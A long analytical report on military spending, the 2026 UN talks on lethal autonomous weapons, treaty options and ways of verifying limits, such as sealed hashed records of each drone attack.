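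Russia is a clearer example. SIPRI found that the military-linked part of Russia's public social budget has grown every year since 2022, while the civilian part has steadily shrunk. The Russian government spent a fifth of its budget on the military in 2025.

Lower military spending isn't always good for people, though. The United States spent 7.5 per cent less in 2025, mainly because it provided much less money for other countries' defence. Ukraine raised its spending by 20 per cent that year, to an estimated 40 per cent of its national output. Judging governments by how little they spend on arms would mean praising the United States for cutting aid and criticising Ukraine for defending itself.

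The low price of drones is also awkward for critics of automated weapons. SIPRI reports that Russia has bought large numbers of cheaper weapons to limit the cost of its war, and that drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare equals about 2 per cent of the world's military spending. A government could fully accept the argument from cost and still replace its tanks with drones. The argument is about the size of military budgets, and does little to show that software shouldn't choose targets.

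### Whether the savings would reach anyone

Governments that spend less on weapons could, for example, cut taxes or borrow less, though campaigners sometimes write as if the money would go to clinics and schools. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom relaunched a campaign called Move the Money in September 2025, according to *Military Spending, the Sustainable Development Goals, and Financing for Peace* (Acheson and Porobić Isaković, 2025).

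The 1990s were a fairly good test of whether lower military spending would benefit human security. In 1994 UNDP proposed that governments pay the savings from lower military spending into a global human security fund. It estimated that falling budgets had already saved $935 billion since 1987, but found no clear link between those savings and spending on human development. Governments never set up the fund on the scale UNDP proposed. Between 1992 and 1997 aid from the main donor countries fell from 0.33 to 0.22 per cent of their national income, so the world's poorest people received little of the money.

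Some of the money saved on the military may have helped people at home. Guterres points out that American social spending grew as the military's share of the economy fell from over 30 per cent during the Second World War to under 5 per cent after 1991. Much of that growth went to pensions and health care for older Americans, who tend to vote.

Governments move money from aid to defence more reliably than the reverse. In February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that Britain would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. The United Nations cites an estimate that recent decisions by donors will reduce aid by 31 per cent between 2024 and 2029. The argument from cost is therefore strongest against a particular increase in military spending that a government pays for by cutting aid or health care. It is much weaker against the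 Pentagon's drone money, because if Congress refused that money, it would probably just borrow less.

A government can also save money without giving up any defence. Somalia halved the cost of its army's rations by buying them centrally through competitive contracts. It also registered its soldiers' biometric data and paid them electronically, so that less of their pay went missing.

### Whether the idea is too broad

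In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) called the idea "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and thought it gave little help to officials choosing between goals. Northland could spend its $500 million on drones, clinics or flood defences, and UNDP's definition counts all three as security without ranking them. Paris suspected that the vagueness was useful, because it held together governments, aid agencies and campaigners who wanted different things. He suggested keeping the term as a label for a field of research.

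One reply is to use the narrower Canadian version and count only threats of violence. Keith Krause, a political scientist in Geneva, preferred this version and pointed out that policy-makers had adopted the idea. The landmine treaty is good evidence that it could guide them. The narrow version would be less useful in choosing between drones and clinics, because it leaves out disease.

In *Rethinking Human Security* (2001), Gary King and Christopher Murray tried to make human security measurable without narrowing the concept. They proposed counting the years of life a person can expect to spend above a minimum level in every important area, such as income, health and political freedom. This measure could in principle be used to compare the benefits of a clinic and a drone, but someone has to choose the minimum levels, and estimating the drone's benefit still requires a guess about the chance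 of war.

National security is vague as well. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers complained in 1952 that it might not have any precise meaning, and governments have used it to justify both nuclear submarines and steel tariffs. Paris is probably right that human security can't rank everything a government might do. But it can still help officials choose between two weapons, because they can at least ask which one is likely to leave fewer people dead, injured or under occupation.

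### Whether it licenses intervention

If the safety of foreigners matters, a powerful state may decide to protect them by force. A Georgetown journal's *Editor's Note* reports that critics, mainly from outside the West, say human security gives rich countries a pretext to interfere in poorer ones. History gives these critics some support. When the Human Security Network's ministers first met, in Norway in May 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and Canada, Norway and the Netherlands belonged to both NATO and the network. In 2011 Canada and Norway also took part in the bombing of Libya, which began as an operation to protect civilians and ended with the fall of the government.

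The UN General Assembly answered this worry in 2012, when it declared in resolution 66/290 that human security does not involve the threat or use of force and does not replace the security of states. But the resolution isn't binding, and a government that wants to intervene can justify doing so in other terms.

Putting human security first should, if done honestly, make intervention harder to justify, because a government would have to account for the people its own bombs would kill and the chaos that might follow. But the intervening government usually makes that estimate itself. Automated weapons could make this problem worse, because even a government that sincerely wants to help has less reason to check whether its help will work if it risks none of its own soldiers.

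### Defence without dominance

Realists, who think states must rely on their own strength because no higher authority will protect them, object that people without an effective defence aren't secure, whatever their government spends on schools. In 1993 the UN Security Council declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran it despite the presence of a small force of Dutch peacekeepers, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. More recently, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

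Supporters of human security can accept this point. Guterres himself writes that some countries must spend scarce money on their armed forces to restore basic safety, and that military spending can make development possible. Ukraine has needed both military and civilian spending at once. It has spent heavily on its army while its partners have provided about $115 billion to keep services such as hospitals and schools running.

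The Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of public figures, based its approach to defence on the security of people and the planet. In *Promoting Security*, a chapter of its 1995 report, it accepted force in self-defence but saw a possible threat to people in armed forces larger than a country needs for its own defence and for UN operations. On that principle, Northland could easily justify buying the interceptors. It would need a special reason to buy drones that can reach Southland's cities, such as evidence that it couldn't stop an invasion without attacking the air bases supporting it.

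Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets heading for towns, shows that a heavily automated system can serve human security, though it protects people on only one side of the conflict.

John Mearsheimer, an American realist, would reject the distinction between defence and dominance. He argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a great power can't know how much strength will be enough, now or in 20 years, so the safest course is to become the strongest state in its region. This uncertainty is real and justifies some margin above the minimum. But if a rival reasons the same way, the two are back in the security dilemma, which Mearsheimer recognised and called a tragedy. His theory is also about the survival of states, which can survive wars that kill a tenth of their people.

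A better argument for dominance, in human terms, is that a strong country can protect people abroad who can't protect themselves. American weapons have saved lives in Ukraine. But this protection depends on the strong country's politics as much as on its strength. In 2025 the United States still spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China did, according to SIPRI, but it gave the Pentagon no new supplemental money for military aid to Ukraine.

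## Whether states can agree on binding limits

If the main military powers will never accept limits on autonomous weapons, there is little point in asking Ukraine or Taiwan to choose limits over an arms race. States have discussed such limits in Geneva since 2014, and the talks have produced a long record of what each will accept.

### Talks that any party can block

Most of the rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are in five protocols, on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and each state chooses which to join. Supporters of binding limits want a sixth, on autonomous weapons.

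The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty at the review conference of December 2021, but Russia, the United States and India were among those that refused. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft elements of an "instrument" by 2026 "without prejudging its nature", because they had not agreed whether it would be a treaty or a declaration.

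The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28 per cent of the time. Real objections aren't random and tend to come from states building the weapons.

The talks have also been slow. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had met for 30 days in three years, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegates had agreed to a shortened format and skipped the general debate.

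The best argument for consensus is that Russia, the United States, China and India all take part, which they might not do if others could outvote them. Some supporters of a treaty accept this argument. South Africa, for example, asked in September for a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks out of the convention.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The expert group adopted its final text by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. (It was really the early hours of the 5th, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.)

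The group spent years on the definition. Its draft from the previous winter, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of the target, so the Harpy would count even though its user decides in advance that it will attack radars.

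In the last session, delegations argued about whether the definition should depend on what a weapon is for or on what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, in den Bosch answered that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording about a system's purpose or main function. A drone with an autonomous mode would apparently count even if its maker had designed it mainly for remote control. This closes a loophole, since a government could otherwise avoid the definition by describing almost any weapon as something else.

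The chair's answer to another question may have opened a loophole. He explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they have only named a category, and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. So a drone that an officer sends to attack a column of eight tanks she has found seems to fall outside the definition, while one sent to attack any tank in the valley falls inside it. But an officer could also designate an enemy brigade, which is a particular formation with several thousand people in it, and leave software to decide which of them to attack. The chair's explanation doesn't specify how large a group can be.

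EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Türkiye's statement on the final day suggests that this description is partly right. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition was only descriptive, that "must" referred to obligations each state already had, and that the text should never become the basis for a binding treaty.

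### Two tiers

The text follows the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The July draft would make it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It would allow other autonomous weapons, subject to human judgement and control, testing, and rules on who is responsible.

The weakness of this design is that its first tier bans very little that isn't already illegal. An army may not use any weapon that it can't direct at a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions so that a treaty would do more than restate the law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow autonomous weapons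 to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A bus can be a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians a few hours later, and a drone searching for buses wouldn't detect the change.

Applied to some examples, the two versions would work roughly like this:

| Weapon | September text | With the Red Cross's additions |
|---|---|---|
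| Drone that flies to a truck its pilot has marked | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Regulated | Regulated |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Regulated | Regulated |
| Drone that searches for buses carrying troops | Regulated | Banned |
| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers | Regulated | Banned |
| Drone whose user can't limit what it hits | Banned | Banned |

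The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

A ban on targeting people would hurt Ukraine militarily, because Ukraine could not send out autonomous drones to look for soldiers when it ran short of pilots. But it could keep terminal guidance and still use software to hunt for armoured vehicles.

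### What the text requires of people

States agreed that complying with the laws of war requires control and human judgement. The United States, which has often been wary of the word "control", praised the paragraphs on this point as a critical advance.

States agreed much less on what control involves. Italy noted that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". Russia said that each state should decide on its own methods. Türkiye insisted that the text doesn't require constant direct control and allows a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has approved. A commander who authorises a swarm to attack vehicles in a district for six hours might satisfy all three governments. The text largely leaves his own government to decide whether he understands enough about the attack to answer for it.

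The July draft was more detailed, with four specific measures for putting human control into practice. Panama complained after the session that the adopted version lacked some of the practical guidance.

### What states cut

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, shows how some of the cuts came about. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things, because it is treaty language. In den Bosch worried that "should" would weaken duties states already had. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and suggested that states return to it in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

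Human Rights Watch lists other losses from the adopted version. The text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, so it is mainly about how armies use them. It covers only the laws of war, not international law as a whole, which leaves out the human rights rules that limit the police. It also drops a reference to ethics.

In den Bosch had tried to save the references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability by defining each term, because some delegations said the terms had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. That objection is fair for explainability, since engineers disagree about when an image-recognition model counts as explainable, but weak for reliability, which armies test in every other weapon they buy. The references were dropped, leaving a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

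Austria said that "a few delegations" had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. States that cared about the paragraphs that were lost had to choose between a weaker text and no text at all.

### The November conference

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama brought a proposal to start negotiating rules to the review conference of 16 to 20 November. The conference ended with a compromise early on 21 November. An expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

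Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had said as early as March that they would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", but the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

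Much of the final argument was over whether to use the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relays a Swiss broadcaster's account in which Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some delegations would not accept it. The delegations settled for "develop", or "elaborate" in the English reports.

In one way, developing an instrument differs less from negotiating one than campaigners suggest, because the group developing it has to write its text, which is most of what negotiators do. The group's goal is also now an "instrument", whereas the previous group's was only "elements". But no state has promised that the result will be binding, and any party can still refuse a protocol in 2028, after armies have spent two more years buying the weapons.

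### Who stood in the way

Reports differ on how much of this was Russia's doing. According to the Los Angeles Times, advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week, though activists also accused the United States. In the Swiss account, both countries opposed binding rules, as did Israel.

The positions that states took in September, recorded by the United Nations, suggest that Russia was far from alone:

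| State | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Russia | More talks; no convincing case for new bans or restrictions |
| United States | A mandate of several years with more meetings, clarifying existing law and sharing national practice |
| India | More time for discussion; no stigma on new technology |
| China | Further development of rules within the convention, on terms everyone accepts |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support |
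| France | Negotiations if possible, but a mandate everyone could accept |
| Austria, South Africa, Panama | Negotiations |

The November outcome is close to what the United States had described. American diplomats had said the group would need several years and more detailed legal and technical work to "develop an instrument." Russia may well have been the loudest opponent, but under a consensus rule, once one state makes clear that it will object, others that agree with it can keep quiet and avoid blame.

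China's position is the hardest to determine. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what people expected of it. A government can support banning such a weapon and still build nearly every kind in use today. China's short statement in September didn't mention a binding treaty but, unlike Russia's, left room for one.

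### How many states want a treaty

Supporters cite several different numbers, and they measure different things.

The General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3 in November 2024, with 13 abstentions. A year later it passed another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against, while China abstained. The full Assembly adopted the first resolution with 166 votes in favour and the second with 164. In October 2026, according to the Red Cross, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations.

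These resolutions don't bind anyone, so states risk little by voting for one. Fewer states have said they want a treaty, and fewer still were ready to start writing one. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 states that had at some point supported binding rules. In September 2025, only 42 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to the campaign's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but it was for support of a binding instrument in general.

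The number of states ready to negotiate is the most informative measure, and it rose quickly. These states make up a majority of the convention's parties, but do not include those with the largest programmes.

### Voluntary promises

Governments that dislike treaties often prefer declarations. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Nearly 60 states eventually endorsed it, but China and Russia never did. Endorsing states are supposed to test their systems properly, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

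The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. China and the United States both backed the call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a slightly more specific document in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the resulting document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. It was not binding, and its signatories agreed to little more than human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and some sharing of information.

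Between 2023 and 2026 the non-binding texts became a little more detailed, but fewer countries signed them. This weakens the hope that such promises will gradually become law. The United Nations has also started wider talks on military AI, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as a new forum for global governance. More forums give more countries a voice, but they also let a reluctant government say that it would rather discuss the matter elsewhere.

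### Ways round the veto

States that want binding rules don't have to wait for Russia's consent.

| Route | What it takes to start | Who could block the result |
|---|---|---|
| The convention's expert group | Already agreed | Any party |
| A conference under Article 8 of the convention | 65 of the 128 parties | Possibly any state that attends |
| A mandate from the General Assembly | A vote of the Assembly | No single state, unless the Assembly chooses consensus |
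| A treaty among willing states | A government that will host the talks | No outsider |

Under Article 8, the least familiar option, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN secretary-general must call a conference open to all states. With 70 parties already in favour of negotiations, there seem to be enough votes to call one. But some of those parties might not want to override Russia and the United States. The convention also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as" the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would probably argue that they could still veto the protocol itself.

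The UN General Assembly has twice produced treaties that powerful states disliked, because no single state could veto them. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013. A few days later, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia has stayed out, and President Trump renounced the American signature in 2019. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after negotiations under an Assembly mandate, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

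### Banning a weapon before armies depend on it

The convention has banned one weapon before it was widely used. In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, the convention's parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled a portable laser it had been about to buy. China, Russia and the United States later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such weapons regularly in war.

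Supporters of a treaty cite this case because it succeeded under the same consensus rule that frustrates them now. But armies gave up very little, since blinding an enemy soldier has few advantages over shooting him. The protocol also still allowed the lasers that armies wanted for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people. It could allow them because its ban depends on what a weapon is designed to do. The 2026 definition depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, so it covers more weapons and gives armies more to object to.

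An older ban is less encouraging. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed to stop dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons and similar aircraft for five years. When they met to renew the ban in 1907, aircraft had begun to look useful, and Germany, France and Russia were among the states that declined to sign. All three bombed from the air in the First World War. Acting early made the first agreement possible, but wasn't enough to preserve it once aircraft became useful weapons.

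Autonomous weapons that attack vehicles or shoot down drones are probably closer to the aircraft of 1907 than to blinding lasers. The comparison is less clear for weapons that target people. Armies have plenty of other ways to attack infantry, but none that needs so few people to operate.

### What the landmine treaty achieved

The landmine treaty is the usual model for an agreement among willing states. In 1996 the parties to the convention tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited any government that wanted a ban to return the following year and sign one, and 122 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

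Some states that never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines changed their behaviour anyway. The United States has hardly used these mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. More than 50 countries once made them, and only about a dozen still do or keep the right to. A later treaty on cluster munitions had a similar effect. Textron, the last firm in the United States to make cluster bombs, stopped in 2016, partly for political reasons, although the United States had never joined the treaty.

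Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,500 in 2013. The decline was partly due to the Mine Ban Treaty, whose members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines and paid for clearance, and partly to the end of several wars. By 2024 the figure was back above 6,000, and Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid mines across much of eastern and southern Ukraine.

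The treaty has also lost five members that border Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, but the treaty doesn't provide for suspension, and a member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends. The United States, which isn't a member, had already agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, so the treaty's influence on non-members was weakening too.

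The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty show that states may abandon a weapons ban when they become frightened. They don't show that the ban was worthless before then. More than 160 states are still members, including Norway, which borders Russia as the departing states do. But a treaty that loses members when war looks likely is least dependable in the places where civilians would most need its protection.

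### Whether a treaty needs the military powers

Critics say a treaty among willing states would bind the wrong countries. If New Zealand and Panama promise not to build drones that hunt people, nobody is safer, because they weren't going to build them. If Poland promises, it gives up a weapon it might need against Russia, which would not be bound. These critics therefore see such a treaty as unilateral restraint by many countries at once.

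Advocates should admit that this is correct about the military balance. A treaty of this kind would not end a race between the United States and China, but it would make some weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use.

Experience with mines suggests that both effects are possible, but they would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons. Anti-personnel mines were cheap and rather old-fashioned, and rich armies had substitutes, whereas drones are central to current military planning. A treaty could stop members from selling complete autonomous weapons to the forces fighting in Sudan, for example, but much of the world's supply of small drones and their parts comes from China. Targeting software is also harder to recognise than a mine, so it would be harder to shame outsiders who broke the rule.

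Russian and American opposition to a treaty is some evidence that it would matter. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so both countries could let others negotiate one and then stay out. Instead they have worked to prevent or weaken it. India's plea in September to avoid "stigmatization" suggests one reason, which is that governments expect a rule might affect their reputation, suppliers and allies even if they never sign. They may also want to avoid years of uncomfortable meetings, so their opposition isn't proof, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a treaty would be worthless.

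A treaty can require the powers that matter to join before it takes effect. This protects other states from disarming alone, but it also lets any one of those powers block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas, is one model for a compromise. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined on the condition that it would not bind them against a country that had not joined or that used gas first. This condition let frightened states sign, but critics could say it reduced the ban to a promise not to use gas first. The main powers in Europe did not use gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, though probably more because they feared retaliation than because of the law.

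A treaty on autonomous weapons could be based on reciprocal restraint. Poland, for example, could agree not to use drones that hunt people unless Russia used them first. Poland would need a way to tell whether a Russian drone had chosen its own target, and it would probably want to keep a few such drones of its own in reserve. Such a treaty would be much weaker than the ban campaigners want, but states near Russia might join it and stay in it.

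## Whether limits on software-driven weapons can be verified

A Polish inspector might take a Russian drone apart and still not be able to tell whether it chose its own targets, because remotely piloted and autonomous drones may differ only in their software.

Reading the software wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, thinks it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself. He expects armed forces to reject a software inspection as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspector found nothing wrong, the forces could upload a different version afterwards. Armies can also spread new targeting software across many units quickly, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

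Some weapons wouldn't need a software update to attack without a person's approval. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes loitering munitions that may switch between requiring that approval and attacking without it, depending on the mission.

The software that chooses a drone's target may run on a separate machine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs directing many drones at once should count as weapons too, because they will soon be able to pick targets and assign drones to them. A drone controlled by such a program acts only on command, so it would look remotely piloted. An inspector would have to find out whether a person had given the command.

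### Why inspections can be dangerous

Arming is expensive, and two rivals who arm equally may end up with about the same balance of power as before. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limit their weapons, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. States rarely do this because inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Someone who visits an air base to look for banned missiles also learns where the fuel is and how well the army guards it.

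Under a workable agreement, each side must reveal enough for the other to catch it cheating, but not so much that the other gains a military advantage it would rather use than keep the agreement. Suppose an inspection must have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat to deter one, but any inspection with more than a 40 per cent chance reveals enough to help an attacker. No inspection then satisfies both sides. If engineers find an inspection method that can reach 70 per cent without revealing that much, the two sides can agree on any level from 60 to 70 per cent.

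Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that organised his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

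Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check whether countries were keeping to the limits without anyone's permission. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, since factories could quickly switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Today, an army whose drones don't work well may want secrecy for the same reason.

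Cold War agreements followed a similar pattern. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. For the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't safely accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

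Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspections may not have caused all of that spending, since some governments refuse limits simply because they want the weapons. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order. That seems too pessimistic, because a hostile state will still keep an agreement if it would lose by breaking it, and the Soviet Union was an adversary of the United States when it signed SALT I. But the design of inspections matters only once both sides want some kind of deal, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* judges that at present they don't.

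### Drones compared with battleships

Autonomous drones are close to the worst case under Coe and Vaynman's theory. An enemy would be eager to study their target-recognition software, because anyone who knows how it recognises a tank can design a decoy or disguise to fool it.

Monitors also have very little time to catch a cheat. Suppose a country's spies have a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing a banned project. A battleship that takes three years to build has only about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret until its launch, while a software update that takes one night has a more than 99 per cent chance of staying secret until it is finished. Monitors therefore have to detect the work before the update, such as testing, or the attacks after it.

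The United States is easier to monitor than China, its main rival. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspections, and Congress debates the Pentagon's drone budget in public, while China publishes no comparable figures. Washington would therefore probably want inspections more than Beijing would, just as it once wanted them more than Moscow did.

### How much checking is enough

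Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it, because a state that benefits from an agreement has something to lose if it is caught. Suppose a state gains 2 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 2(1 − *d*) − 6*d* on average, or 2 − 8*d*, which is negative when *d* is above 25 per cent. Three independent checks, each with a 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating, would be enough, since together they would have a 27 per cent chance.

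The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends as much on the punishment as on the gain. If undetected cheating gained 20, because the drones could win a war on the first day, the chance would have to be above 77 per cent. If the gain were still 2 but other governments only complained, so that a detected cheat lost 1 instead of 6, the chance would have to be above 67 per cent.

Monitoring can also protect the state that keeps its word, because early warning might give it time to buy interceptors or disperse its aircraft. In the stag hunt, a state prefers mutual restraint to leading alone. If a warning raises its score from 0 to 1 when the rival cheats, the state needs to be only 50 per cent confident that the rival will hold back before it restrains itself, instead of about 67 per cent.

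If the warning arrives in time in only half of cases, the state scores 0.5 on average when its rival cheats, and it needs to be 60 per cent confident. Evidence that arrives a year after an attack gives no warning, though it may deter cheating.

### Counting hardware

The simplest rule to check would be a ban on all armed vehicles without crews. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought inspectors could verify it fairly easily, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. But around 40 countries now own armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they won't give them up soon.

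States could still limit the number, size, range or payload of large drones and uncrewed ships, or the number of launchers. Under earlier European agreements, governments exchanged photographs of their tanks and details such as weight and main gun calibre. Altmann suggests a similar exchange for uncrewed weapons that would also include their size. States could then use satellites to count the larger ones at bases, and inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon attachment points under the wings.

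These limits would not show whether a drone was autonomous, but they would reduce the harm a fleet could do if its owner changed the software. They would not work for small drones. CSIS reports that Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. Many of the parts are ordinary civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that an agreement is harder to reach when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, and when the civilian economy uses the technology widely. Both conditions apply to small drones.

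A range limit is also easy to get round, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when lorries carried its small drones most of the way to Russian air bases.

Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, concluded that the number of weapons would matter less than their capabilities, and that arms control would have to find ways to limit how armies use them.

### Sealed records of each attack

Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, and Altmann had already suggested a way to do this. A treaty would require a person to order every attack, and each army would keep records that it couldn't secretly change later. The scheme would work like this:

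1. An operator chooses a target and orders an attack. Her console records the images she saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A program turns the record into a *hash*, a short string of characters. Changing any part of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A tamper-proof device stores the hash and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its design is public.
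4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. The army keeps the full records.
6. Months later, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular attack, calculate its hash again and compare the two.

If a weapon fired before the operator's command, or its glass box held no matching hash, the army would have some explaining to do.

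The scheme largely avoids the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. A spy who stole the organisation's database would get only meaningless strings of characters, and the army would reveal its records only after they had lost their military value. Altmann disagrees with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's view that such weapons are "currently technically unverifiable". He says that armies already record their remote attacks and that the extra software exists.

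But a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the attack. An army could film an operator at a console while software made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. The record could show that an operator approved 50 targets in ten minutes, but not what she was thinking.

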